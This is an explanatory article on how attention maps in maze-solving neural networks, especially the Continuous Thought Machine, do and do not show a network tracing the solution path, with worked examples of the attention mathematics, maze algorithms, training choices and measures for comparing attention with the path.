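# Attention maps as traces of solution paths in neural networks that solve mazes and other planning puzzles

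## What is an attention map, and what does it mean for a network to solve a maze?

An attention map shows where a neural network takes information from at one step of its computation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. Many networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each location in the input a share between 0 and 1, called its attention weight, and reads from all locations at once in proportion to these weights. If the input is a maze, a researcher can draw the weights over the grid as a heatmap, with brighter areas for higher weights.

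In some maze solvers, the bright spot on the attention map moves over time. The best-known case is the Continuous Thought Machine, a network that Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) built at the company Sakana AI, where the spot moves along the correct route from start to goal. This movement alone doesn't show that a network has learned a general method for solving mazes, or that the map explains how it reaches its answer, though either may be true of a given network. A network can solve a maze without following the route, and it could also follow the route through one maze without having a method that works on others.

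### From scores to a picture

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention. For each input location $i$ the network computes two vectors (lists of numbers): a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The part of the network that does the reading supplies a third vector, the query $q$. The network matches the query against every key and reads out the values in proportion to the match:

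$$w_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query, and $q\cdot k_i$ is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way.

Suppose there are three locations, the vectors have four entries, and the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is 0.67 of the first value plus 0.24 of the second plus 0.09 of the third. Without the division, the weights would be much more uneven, at about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues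 divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

The location with a score of 0 still gets a weight of 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so the heatmap usually has a brightest place even at a step where what the network reads contributes nothing to the answer. The map also leaves out the values. If a location has a weight of 0.67 but a value close to zero, the network takes almost nothing from it. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention explains a network's output.

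Most networks run several attention mechanisms in parallel, called heads, and each learns its own way of producing queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with 64-entry vectors instead of one head with 512-entry vectors, arguing that a single head has to average over information that several heads can keep separate. A drawing that averages over heads has the same problem. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on one corridor and another puts 0.9 on a different corridor, their average shows two spots of about 0.45, a pattern that neither head has.

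The number of maps depends on where the query comes from. In cross-attention, the query comes from one part of the network, and the keys and values come from a separate input such as an image. Each head has one query per step and yields one map per step. In self-attention, the positions of a single sequence or grid attend to one another, so every position has its own query and its own map. A grid of 20 squares gives 20 maps for each head in each layer. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads, so it would yield 960 maps for that grid, and researchers would have to choose which to show.

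The Continuous Thought Machine uses cross-attention. An ordinary image network first turns the picture of the maze into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small neighbourhood, and these vectors supply the keys and values. Darlow and colleagues average the attention weights over the heads and lay the result over the maze as a heatmap. Each reading step gives one attention map. The places attended to over successive steps form an attention trace, which people compare with the solution path.

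### Three ways of writing down a solution

The rest of this section uses the small maze below. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall, and the other letters are open cells. Moves go up, down, left or right.

```
S A B C D
# E # F #
H I # J K
# # # # G
```

The solution path is S, A, B, C, F, J, K, G, which takes seven moves. The maze has two dead ends, a short one at D and a longer one through E and I to H.

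Researchers have had networks output this answer in three forms. The simplest to score is a mask, a grid the same size as the maze with a 1 on every cell of the path and a 0 everywhere else. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained networks to produce masks from images of mazes and counted an answer as correct only if every pixel was right. For the maze above, the top row of the mask would be 1 1 1 1 0.

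Another form is a list of moves. Darlow and colleagues require exactly 100 entries, each of them Left, Right, Up, Down or Wait. Here the list would be Right, Right, Right, Down, Down, Right, Down, followed by 93 Waits. They ignore any moves after the 100th.

The last form is a sequence of tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary), with one token for each cell, such as S, A, B, C. This form suits transformers of the kind that write text, which produce one token at a time and use each token they have produced as part of the input for the next.

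In a maze without loops, the mask and the list hold the same information, since following the 1s from the start turns the mask into the list. But this conversion takes computation that a network that outputs a mask never has to do.

### Two algorithms, run by hand

Breadth-first search sends a wave out from the start. Mark S with 0. Mark its open neighbours with 1, their unmarked open neighbours with 2, and continue until the wave reaches the goal:

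```
0 1 2 3 4
# 2 # 4 #
4 3 # 5 6
# # # # 7
```

At step 4 the wave is at F on the path, at D in one dead end, and at H at the bottom of the other. The algorithm marks the path later, by stepping back from G through K, J, F, C, B and A to S, each time to a neighbour with a lower number. So breadth-first search follows the path only in its second phase, from the goal to the start.

Dead-end filling finds the solution path without walking along it. It fills in any open cell, other than S and G, that has only one open neighbour, and repeats until no such cell is left. The first round fills D and H. This leaves I with only one open neighbour, so the second round fills I, and the third fills E. The cells that remain open are the solution path.

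Breadth-first search and dead-end filling are both general algorithms, meaning that each solves every maze of some class, whatever its size, given enough steps, but the classes differ. Opening the wall between I and J creates a loop with two routes to the goal, each seven moves long. Breadth-first search still returns a shortest route, choosing arbitrarily between the two. Dead-end filling removes D and H and then stops with the whole loop still open, so the remaining cells do not form a single path.

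Some trained networks behave much like this. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compared the masks of DT-Net, a recurrent network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly), with the output of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two agreed on 98.8 percent of the mazes, counting those where both gave the same wrong answer. This is imperfect evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling, because DT-Net also fails on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve, namely ones whose start has several open neighbours.

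Depth-first search does move through the maze from the start. It follows one corridor until it gets stuck, then returns to the last junction with an untried exit. If it tries exits in the order down, right, up, left, it visits S, A, E, I and H, backtracks out of that branch, and continues through B, C, F, J and K to G. Its trace would cover the solution path plus one detour. A trace that runs from start to goal with no detours is consistent with the second phase of a breadth-first search that began at the goal, and equally with a network that has already found the answer by some other means and is now reading it off. It is not consistent with this depth-first search or with the wave of a breadth-first search from S.

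### Why the form of the answer matters

Dead-end filling and the wave are both local rules, which makes them easy for certain networks. In a local rule, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and that of its neighbours, and every cell applies the same rule at the same time. Grids that work this way are called cellular automata and have long been used to find paths. *Cellular Automata Applications in Shortest Path Problem* (Tsompanas, Dourvas and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which each cell stores a pointer to the neighbour from which the wave arrived. Following the pointers back from the destination gives the path.

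A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, is a local rule too. Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* by setting a network's parameters by hand. Their network repeats one convolutional layer to flood the maze from both ends, while a counter in each cell records how long ago a flood arrived. Where the two floods meet, the network marks the cell as path, and the mark then spreads to the neighbours that were flooded one step earlier. In the maze above, the floods meet at C and F, so the path would appear from the middle outwards. The path emerged differently in a network they trained, which first activated every open cell, then strengthened the ones between start and goal while the rest faded.

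So a network can produce a correct mask without attention and without representing which cell comes first. However, *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) notes that the wave takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the path, which can grow as $n^2$ in an $n \times n$ maze. A network with a fixed number of layers and purely local rules will therefore have too few steps for a long enough path.

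Darlow and colleagues chose the list of moves to rule out local solutions of this kind. The fifth entry is correct only if it is the right move after the first four, so the network needs to know which cells are on the path and their order. This is a real difference, but a smaller one than it may seem, because the numbers left by the wave already give the order. The fifth move, for example, ends at the path cell marked 5. A network that had computed those numbers could fill in the whole list at once. The task therefore doesn't require a network to trace the path one step at a time, and if its attention does follow the path this way, that is a finding about the network.

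A network that outputs the path as cell tokens has to write the cells in order, so attention that advances along the path as the tokens appear is much less surprising.

### Memorising, generalising, extrapolating

What it means for a network to solve mazes depends on which mazes it solves. A network that has only memorised its training examples can solve those mazes but not new ones. A stronger result is solving new mazes of the same size and kind as those in training. Extrapolation means solving mazes that are larger or have longer paths than any in training.

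Earle and colleagues have a clear example of how far these come apart. They trained on 16×16 mazes and tested on new ones of that size and on 32×32 mazes. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no built-in sense of neighbourhood, had 16 million parameters and reached 70.7 percent accuracy on its training mazes, 13.9 percent on new ones and 0 on the larger ones. Most of what it had learned was about the particular mazes it had seen. Their neural cellular automaton, with 86,400 parameters, scored 99.7, 96.8 and 84.8 percent. (Training was fickle, however. Elsewhere in the paper an automaton of the same size averages only 78.7 percent on its training mazes, with a spread of 44 points between runs, so some runs probably failed outright.)

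Solving new mazes of the training size is limited evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks and feed-forward networks, which pass the input once through a fixed stack of layers, on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels. Both kinds solved more than 97 percent of new 9×9 mazes. On 13×13 mazes, at a depth of 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 29.7 percent and the feed-forward ones 22.5 percent. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions of their central block solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70 percent when the researchers let them run for five more repetitions. An algorithm should also improve on harder problems when it gets more steps, but it should solve close to 100 percent of them, which these networks did not.

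Knutson and colleagues likewise define learning an algorithm as learning a correct and interpretable one that scales to harder problems. A maze can be harder without being larger. The loop in the example above made dead-end filling fail without adding any cells to the path.

### Describing attention and changing it

An attention map shows the attention weights a network computed on a given maze. It would look the same whether or not the rest of the network used the information those weights brought in.

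A probe is also a description, but of a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from those activations. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained such classifiers on a feed-forward image network. The classifiers correctly named the object in a new picture 81.6 percent of the time from the first block of layers and 90.6 percent from the fourth. In a maze solver, a probe might test whether the activations reveal that cell F lies on the path. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

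Finding out whether a network uses something requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internals made to see whether its answer changes. Attention to a location is easy to block, because setting the location's score to minus infinity before the softmax makes its weight exactly zero. In the worked case, removing the middle location raises the other two weights from 0.67 and 0.09 to 0.88 and 0.12. The transformer normally uses the same operation to keep a position from reading symbols that come later in the output. If blocking attention to cell F makes the list of moves go wrong from the fourth move on, the network needed to read that cell. If the list stays correct, the network may not have used what it read from F, or it may have got the same information from a neighbouring feature vector, another head or an earlier step. A single deletion isn't enough to distinguish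 these possibilities.

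## How does the Continuous Thought Machine's attention come to follow a maze path?

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) takes in one picture of a maze and processes it over 75 internal steps, called ticks, while the picture stays the same. At every tick it reads from the picture through attention and produces a complete list of 100 moves. Training rewards correct moves but doesn't directly supervise the attention. The attention still comes to follow the path, partly because of how the network makes its queries and partly because of how Darlow and colleagues trained it.

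### One internal tick

The CTM carries a vector of 2,048 numbers from tick to tick. Each entry is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. The ticks form a loop, which is easiest to enter at the synapse model, a multilayer network that mixes the neurons with one another. It takes the current activations $z^t$ together with $o^t$, the vector that attention has just read from the picture, and computes one new incoming value for each neuron:

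$$a^t = f_{\text{syn}}(z^t, o^t)$$

The maze solver's synapse model has 16 layers. The first eight reduce the signal to 16 numbers and the last eight expand it again, while shortcut connections carry detail around the narrow middle.

In most networks, one fixed function turns every incoming value into an activation. In the CTM each neuron $d$ has a small private network $g_d$, with a hidden layer of 32 units, which takes in the neuron's last 25 incoming values:

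$$z_d^{t+1} = g_d\left(a_d^{t-24}, \dots, a_d^{t}\right)$$

Each neuron's private network lets it respond to how its input has been changing as well as to the input's current size. By the paper's formula, these networks account for about 1.7 million of the maze solver's 32 million parameters.

The CTM doesn't use the activations directly, either to steer attention or to produce the route. It uses a number for each chosen pair of neurons, which Darlow and colleagues call their synchronisation. This is the dot product of the two neurons' activity histories, with an optional discount for older ticks:

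$$S_{ij}^t = \frac{\lambda_1 z_i^1 z_j^1 + \dots + \lambda_t z_i^t z_j^t}{\sqrt{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_t}}, \qquad \lambda_\tau = e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}$$

Here $\lambda_\tau$ is the discount for tick $\tau$, and the network learns the decay rate $r_{ij}$ separately for each pair. Suppose neuron $i$ has activations 1, −1 and 2 over three ticks, and neuron $j$ has 1, −1 and 1. The products are 1, 1 and 2. Without decay, they sum to 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives 2.31. If the decay halves a product's weight each tick, the sum is 0.25 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.75, and dividing by $\sqrt{1.75}$ gives 2.08. The formula doesn't subtract each neuron's average, so "synchronization" is a slightly loose name for the result. Without decay, two neurons that both stay at 2 for three ticks get 6.93, far more than the pair that rises and falls together.

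To make the attention query, the CTM takes 32 of its neurons and computes the synchronisation of every pair among them, counting each neuron's pairing with itself. That gives 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into the query:

$$q^t = W_{\text{in}}\, S_{\text{action}}^t$$

The query then goes through ordinary cross-attention, in which each of the 16 heads spreads its weight over a 10×10 grid of image features. The result is a new vector $o$ of 512 numbers, which goes into the synapse model. The route comes from synchronisation too, through a different matrix and a different set of 32 neurons:

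$$y^t = W_{\text{out}}\, S_{\text{out}}^t$$

Here $y^t$ holds 500 numbers, a score for each of the five possible moves at each of the 100 positions in the list. The model outputs the whole list anew at every tick, so the output format doesn't dictate when attention should move to each part of the path.

In the published code, the CTM begins each tick by computing a query from its activity up to the end of the previous tick. The first tick has no previous activity, so the CTM uses learned starting values that are the same for every maze, which makes the first query the same for every maze too. That query can still pick out the start, because the start is the only red pixel in the picture and a query that matches a "red" feature will match it anywhere. Later queries can depend on what the network has read from the maze.

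Darlow and colleagues first tried making queries and outputs from the activations of a single tick, but the neurons oscillated and they couldn't get stable behaviour. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, the shorter version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Darlow, Regan and colleagues give a different reason for avoiding this approach, which is that it ties the neurons too tightly to the task and limits how they can vary. SensorimotorAI's write-up of a talk, *Continuous Thought Machines and how to think about thought (Luke Darlow)* (2026), is closer to the original account, explaining that single-tick activations shift too fast for later layers to read reliably, while sums over time are steadier. Darlow called the resemblance to brains a happy coincidence, although the papers present synchronisation as an idea taken from biology.

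This steadiness probably helps explain why the attention moves smoothly. Without decay, the newest product at tick 50 is one of about fifty terms, and only about 3 percent of the neuron pairs in the maze solver learned any meaningful decay. Most of the numbers used to compute the query therefore change gradually, which tends to move the bright spot smoothly, although a small change in the query can still change the weights a lot when two locations have nearly equal scores. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from the formula rather than from anything the network learned about mazes.

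### The maze task and its loss

Darlow and colleagues generated 50,000 mazes as 39×39-pixel images, with a red pixel marking the start and a green one marking the goal. They used 45,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Training ran for a million steps of 64 mazes each, which repeated each training maze about 1,400 times, so only the CTM's results on the test mazes are strong evidence of how well it solves mazes.

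Darlow and colleagues also left out positional embeddings, the vectors that many attention networks add to each location's features to mark where it is. Without them, shuffling the 100 feature vectors, each with its key and value, would give the CTM exactly the same $o$. They wanted to force the network to build its own representation of the maze and to let it accept larger pictures without modification.

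The loss, the number that training tries to make small, has an unusual form. The CTM produces a route at every tick, so there are 75 routes to score. Darlow and colleagues take the tick with the lowest loss and the tick at which the network is most certain, and average the two:

$$L = \frac{\mathcal{L}^{t_1} + \mathcal{L}^{t_2}}{2}, \qquad t_1 = \arg\min_t \mathcal{L}^t, \quad t_2 = \arg\max_t \mathcal{C}^t$$

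Certainty $\mathcal{C}^t$ is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the prediction. It is 0 when the network gives all five moves the same probability and 1 when it gives one move all the probability. A wrong route at any other tick does not add to the loss. According to SensorimotorAI, Darlow spent a month refining this loss and described its effect as "freedom of thought".

This freedom makes the trace more interesting. The loss would be just as low for a network that attended to parts of the maze in any order for 74 ticks and produced the correct route on the last tick. A network could also settle on its route early and attend to anything afterwards.

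### Comparison with other networks

Darlow and colleagues compared the CTM with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network, and with a feed-forward network. Like the CTM, the LSTMs ran for many ticks on an unchanging image and had no positional embeddings. The feed-forward network had no attention. It received all the image features at once in a fixed order, which gave it the position of each feature.

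| Network | Parameters | Result on the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| CTM, 75 ticks | 31,998,330 | nearly perfect on training mazes, high accuracy on test mazes, including long paths |
| LSTM, 1 layer, 50 or 75 ticks | 42,298,688 | best LSTM (at 50 ticks), fails after about 20 moves |
| LSTM, 2 layers, 50 or 75 ticks | 75,869,504 | less stable in training, worse than the best single-layer run |
| LSTM, 3 layers, 50 or 75 ticks | 109,440,320 | less stable in training, worse than the best single-layer run |
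| Feed-forward | 54,797,632 | overfits, low accuracy on test mazes |

The gap in accuracy widens with path length. The best LSTM had begun to learn the task, but its accuracy fell sharply about 20 moves along the path, while the CTM remained accurate on much longer routes. The CTM had fewer parameters than all the models it was compared with, so its advantage doesn't come from size.

The comparison supports the claim that the CTM is much easier to train on this task with these settings, which is weaker than Darlow and colleagues' conclusion that neural dynamics and synchronisation make the difference. They kept the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) the same across networks, and they report that the LSTMs were unstable in training. An LSTM tuned as patiently as the CTM might get further than 20 moves. In the conference version, they acknowledge that their comparisons have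 limited depth because they preferred to cover many tasks.

That version keeps the same mazes, settings and parameter counts, and adds another experiment. Darlow and colleagues removed the private neuron networks from one CTM and synchronisation from another, matched the parameter counts, and also gave an LSTM synchronisation. They report that the combination of private networks and synchronisation is key to the CTM's success. This is better evidence about the architecture than the original comparison because it changes one component at a time. But it concerns how well the networks solve the task, and synchronisation could be necessary for learning long routes without being necessary for producing a path-shaped trace.

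The feed-forward network received the image features and their positions but still did poorly on new mazes. If those features already contained the finished route in an easily readable form, its hidden layer of 2,048 units should have been able to extract it. So the CTM probably works out much of the route during its ticks, although the two models' image networks were trained separately and may have learned different features.

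### What the attention did

In Darlow and colleagues' averaged attention maps, the bright area moved step by step along a plausible path and stopped at the network's predicted endpoint. On a maze whose goal lay within 100 moves, attention had settled on the goal by about tick 75. The researchers summarised the movement with arrows between the centres of mass of successive maps.

The CTM also ran for 150 ticks, twice as long as in training, on a maze with a path much longer than 100 moves. Its attention continued along the path past the hundredth move, although the network could output only 100 moves and training had never rewarded any beyond that. Sakana AI's announcement, *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*, highlights this result and stresses that nobody designed the network to trace paths.

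In *Question regarding Positional Information and Internal World Models in CTM*, a GitHub discussion, a member of the team said that the attention heads attend to several places at once and that some appear to gather a more global view of the maze. This was an intuition from watching the animations slowly, not a measured result. If it is right, the averaged map shows only part of what the attention does, and perhaps not the part that finds the route.

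The absence of detours supports the same conclusion. At a junction, the averaged attention continues down the correct branch, but the junction alone doesn't show which branch is correct, so something must have ruled out the dead end by then. The image network could have done this, since its convolutional layers can apply a local rule such as dead-end filling a few times before the first tick. The heads with the more global view could also have done it, or some computation among the neurons that never appears in the attention. According to the discussion on GitHub, the team sometimes saw the attention go down a path early in training and then double back to correct a mistake, but this stopped as the network improved. That looks like search that later became unnecessary or moved somewhere the maps don't show.

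### Does the network have to imagine the maze ahead?

Darlow and colleagues argue from the trace that, without positional embeddings, the CTM must form its query "by 'imagining' the future state of the maze". They compare this to episodic future thinking, the human ability to picture events that haven't happened yet. The conference version repeats the claim, and SensorimotorAI's account of the 2026 talk still describes the network as forced to build an internal world model.

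The CTM makes its query before it reads from the next place, so the query must already contain something that matches that place's key and no others. In this limited sense, the network anticipates what it will find. It also needs some memory of where it has been, because in the middle of a corridor the way back looks much like the way forward.

The step from there to imagining assumes that the keys carry no information about position. Leaving out positional embeddings doesn't ensure this. Convolutional layers usually pad the edges of a picture with zeros, so that a pixel at the edge has the same number of neighbours as any other, and the zeros give away where the edge is. Take a row of six identical pixels, each with the value 1, and a layer that replaces every pixel with the sum of itself and its left neighbour. The first pixel has no left neighbour, so the layer uses a 0 there. Applying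 the layer three times gives:

```
input      1 1 1 1 1 1
1st pass   1 2 2 2 2 2
2nd pass   1 3 4 4 4 4
3rd pass   1 4 7 8 8 8
```

The pixels started out identical, but after three passes the first three have the values 1, 4 and 7, which distinguish them from one another and from the rest. Each further pass extends the effect of the edge one pixel inward. Other filters can do the same from the right, the top and the bottom, and together they can encode something close to coordinates.

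The CTM's image network almost certainly uses padding. It consists of the first two groups of layers of ResNet-34, a standard image network, which contain 14 convolutional layers of 3×3 pixels after the initial one. Without padding, each of these layers would trim the picture at every edge, and a 39-pixel-wide picture would shrink to nothing before the last one. The network actually produces a 10×10 grid, a quarter of 39 rounded up, as padded layers would. About half of the layers work at that final resolution, so the effect of an edge can reach every location on the grid. In principle, the CTM could therefore learn to attend to the location two to the right of the current one, much as it could with positional embeddings.

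Some evidence suggests that the network doesn't depend entirely on the edges of the picture. The same network also works, though less well, on 99×99-pixel pictures, where the middle of the maze is too far from any edge for padding to mark it. Darlow and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the greater distances between start and goal. Partial reliance on padding could also explain the drop, so the network may still use padding to some extent.

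Another possible explanation requires no coordinates. Because of the 15 convolutional layers, each feature vector can draw on far more of the image than the roughly 4×4 pixels it represents. The vector at one place may therefore already describe how the corridor continues, for instance that it turns down and then meets a junction. The network could then form its next query to match a place that fits this description. It would find each place using the features from the previous one, without needing a representation of the whole maze. It would still have to distinguish corridors that look alike, perhaps by using its memory.

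Two experiments would separate these accounts from imagining. A researcher could train a probe to read row and column from the keys. If the probe failed, position would not be available there in a simple form, and the argument of Darlow and colleagues would be much stronger. A researcher could also retrain the CTM with wrap-around padding, which treats the left edge as adjacent to the right one and so removes the zeros that reveal the edges. The black border of the maze would still mark them, so a careful experiment would also have to address that, for example by placing each maze at a random position on a larger canvas. The probe would take little work, since Sakana AI's *Continuous Thought Machines* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes a trained maze solver and several sets of mazes.

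Until someone does this, the architecture is good evidence that the query depends on what the network has read so far, but the claim that the network imagines the maze ahead is an interpretation. The claim that the task *requires* an internal world model is even weaker, because it depends on ruling out every other source of positional information, and padding is a common one.

### Learning the route from the start outward

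In the maze task, the loss described above has another component that is relevant to the direction of the trace. At each tick, the loss counts only the moves that the network already gets right, plus the next five, instead of scoring all 100 moves from the beginning of training. Darlow and colleagues call this a curriculum, meant to let the network learn the maze gradually from start to finish.

Suppose the network gets the first 12 moves of a route right. The loss then covers moves 1 to 17 and ignores the other 83. Once the network gets 17 right, the loss extends to move 22. A network that gets nothing right has to learn the first five moves and can output anything it likes for the rest. (The code printed for this loss, in both versions of the paper, is a copy of the image-classification loss and doesn't contain the curriculum, so details such as how the count treats a correct move after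 a wrong one aren't clear from it.)

The curriculum makes one pattern of attention easy to learn, though it doesn't reward any particular pattern. Early in training, the only useful information lies within a few moves of the red pixel, so the network learns to look there. When the loss is extended by five moves, the network can already read the first stretch, and the smallest change that helps is to spend a few more ticks reading a little further. After many such extensions, one would expect attention to start at the red pixel and move outward. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that the network "develops this approach itself through learning", but didn't mention that the training presented the route in that order.

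The curriculum might also help explain why the attention continues past the hundredth move. Throughout training, it encouraged the network to attend slightly beyond the part of the route it had mastered. If the network learned to always attend further along the path, its attention would continue past move 100 when it had ticks left. This is a guess, but it is compatible with everything that Darlow and colleagues saw.

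The curriculum may not be the only cause. The LSTMs were trained with it too and got stuck after about 20 moves, so it isn't enough to produce a long route, let alone a long trace. The output format also favours the start of the path, regardless of the loss. The list begins with the first move, and when a path is longer than 100 moves, the target leaves out the end. On those mazes, a network that worked backwards from the goal would spend its first ticks on moves that aren't in the target.

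The same team's work on parity, a task for which it describes no such curriculum, gives more direct evidence. The CTM receives a row of 64 values, each 1 or −1, and must state at each position whether the number of −1s so far is even or odd. Darlow and colleagues found that it still learned the early positions first, presumably because they are the easiest. They trained the same network from three random starting points, and two of the runs reached perfect accuracy. The attention moved from the beginning of the row to the end in one of these runs, and from the end to the beginning in the other. So a CTM can learn from the start outward without being made to, and learning in that order doesn't fix the direction the attention moves. The parity network did have positional embeddings, which make it easier to attend to positions in any order, so the result may not carry over fully to mazes.

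Some parity networks worked backwards, and this seems to carry over to mazes to some extent. The team member on GitHub mentions instances in which a maze solver did the same. There are no numbers for how often this happened or how well those networks did. If they had the same curriculum, that curriculum at most makes a forward trace likely, and the forward trace in the published pictures is one of several that training can produce.

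The published comparison includes no CTM trained on mazes without the curriculum, so it can't show how much the curriculum contributes. One test would be to score all 100 moves from the start of training and see whether the network still learns and how its attention moves. If it failed to learn, however, the test would reveal little about the attention trace. A better test would reverse the curriculum, using mazes with paths of at most 100 moves and scoring the moves nearest the goal first. If attention then ran from the goal to the start, the order of training would largely determine its direction, but if it still ran from the start, the task or the architecture would have to explain it.

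## How is a path read off an attention map, and how is the match measured?

The evidence that the CTM's attention follows the solution path is visual. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that "we can actually see it following the path", and the maze sections of the paper by Darlow and colleagues give no number for how closely the attention and the path match. The picture depends partly on how the researcher converted the attention weights into an image, and some common choices can make a trace look more like a path than it is.

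### From weights to arrows

For a single maze, the CTM computes 75 ticks × 16 heads × 100 locations = 120,000 attention weights. To draw the trace, a researcher:

1. records the weights at every tick;
2. averages them over the heads, or keeps the heads apart;
3. enlarges the 10×10 grid of weights to the size of the maze picture;
4. lays the result over the maze as a heatmap;
5. finds the centre of mass of each map and joins successive centres with arrows.

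Averaging over heads favours whatever most heads do. Suppose ten of the 16 heads put all their weight on one location on the path, and the other six each put theirs on a different location. The averaged map has a weight of 0.63 at the shared location and only 0.06 at each of the other six, which are easy to miss. The network would appear only to follow the path, even if those six heads were finding it. Examining each head separately avoids this but gives 1,200 maps per maze, and among that many, one may match the path by chance.

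The enlargement in step 3 hides how coarse the map is. Each weight covers about 4×4 pixels of the picture. When corridors and walls are one pixel wide, a block includes parts of two parallel corridors and the walls around them, and roughly half of its pixels are open. The map therefore can't show whether attention is on a corridor or the wall beside it, or on the solution path or a dead end that runs alongside it in the same block. Larger pictures don't help, since a 99×99 maze gives a 25×25 grid and each weight still covers about 4×4 pixels.

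Enlarging the attention grid smoothly makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. Between neighbouring locations with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, it adds intermediate values such as 0.4, although the network has no weights there. Hard-edged squares would look worse but be more accurate, though each feature vector also draws on pixels outside its square.

Networks that receive the maze as a sequence of tokens, one per cell, don't have this problem, because each cell has its own attention weight. The maze-dataset library, which Darlow and colleagues used to generate their mazes, can print a maze's tokens coloured by attention weight, according to understanding-search's *docs for maze-dataset v1.4.0*.

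The colours of the overlay can mislead too. Attention spread evenly over 100 locations gives each of them 0.01. If the plotting program stretches the colours so that the highest weight in every map is equally bright, a map that peaks at 0.02 looks as focused as one that peaks at 0.9. A single colour scale for all ticks prevents this. Darlow and colleagues also draw the heatmap over the route that the network outputs at that tick, which gives the viewer a line to match the bright area to. (Another of their figures, with rainbow-coloured routes through small and large mazes, is easy to mistake for an attention trace. The colours there mark predicted moves.)

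### The centre of mass can be where no head attends

The centre of mass is the average position of all the locations, with each location counted in proportion to its weight:

$$c = \sum_i w_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the row and column of location $i$. Suppose one head puts all its weight on row 1, column 1, and another puts all its weight on row 1, column 5. Their centre is row 1, column 3, which neither head attends to and which may be a wall. In the lettered maze from the first section, these two locations are the start S and the dead end D, and the centre falls on B, an open cell of the solution path. This is worse than a centre on a wall, because the arrow looks right even though neither head attends to B.

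Weak attention spread over the whole grid also pulls the centre towards the middle. Suppose a 10×10 grid has a bright spot in column 10 and the rest of the attention is spread evenly, with its centre at column 5.5. If the spot holds 0.2 of the attention, the overall centre is at column 6.4, and if it holds 0.8, the centre is at column 9.1. A network that increased its attention to the same spot from 0.2 to 0.8 would therefore produce an arrow almost three columns long.

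Darlow and colleagues describe the arrows on their photographs as an approximation of the centre of mass. The appendix they cite for the details covers the network's architecture and training settings instead, so the paper doesn't explain whether, for example, they dropped weak weights first. A simple check is to mark the brightest location at each tick as well. It is always one the network attends to, though it can jump when two weights are nearly equal. Where it lies far from the centre of mass, the attention is split or diffuse and the arrow isn't reliable.

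### Measures that replace the eye

The simplest measure is attention mass, the sum of the weights on a chosen set of cells, such as those on the solution path. If the path $P$ takes up $|P|$ of the grid's $N$ cells, evenly spread attention would put a share $|P|/N$ on it. Dividing the mass by this share gives the lift over chance:

$$M(P) = \sum_{i \in P} w_i, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{M(P)}{|P|/N}$$

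The lift can't exceed $N/|P|$. If a path passes through 40 of the CTM's 100 locations, the lift is at most 2.5, even when attention follows the path perfectly. On a finer grid, the same path would take up a smaller share of the locations and could reach a higher lift, so lifts from grids of different resolution aren't comparable.

To ask how local attention is, a researcher can divide the mass in a neighbourhood by the number of cells in it. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, did this for a transformer that solves 30×30 mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. One kind of update, called L, receives the maze as input, while the other, called H, doesn't. For each cell on the solution path, they measured how much more attention it gave to nearby cells during L-updates than during H-updates. These are the differences in the last of the network's four layers, for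 path cells with no error next to them:

| Neighbourhood | Extra attention per cell | Extra attention in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 direct neighbours | 0.037 | 0.15 |
| 8 surrounding cells | 0.027 | 0.22 |
| 24 cells of a 5×5 window | 0.013 | 0.31 |

The per-cell figures show that the extra attention is densest right next to the cell, even though the totals (the per-cell figures times the number of cells) grow with the window. For comparison, attention spread evenly over the whole maze would give each cell 1/900, or about 0.001.

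Normalised entropy measures how concentrated attention is:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log w_i}{\log N}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when a single cell gets all the attention and 1 when every cell gets the same amount. Attention split equally between two cells in a 900-cell maze gives 0.10. Shen and colleagues found that, in the same layer and for the same path cells, entropy was 0.40 lower in L-updates than in H-updates, a large difference on this scale. But entropy doesn't depend on where the attention is, so a network that put all its attention on one wall cell would also score 0.

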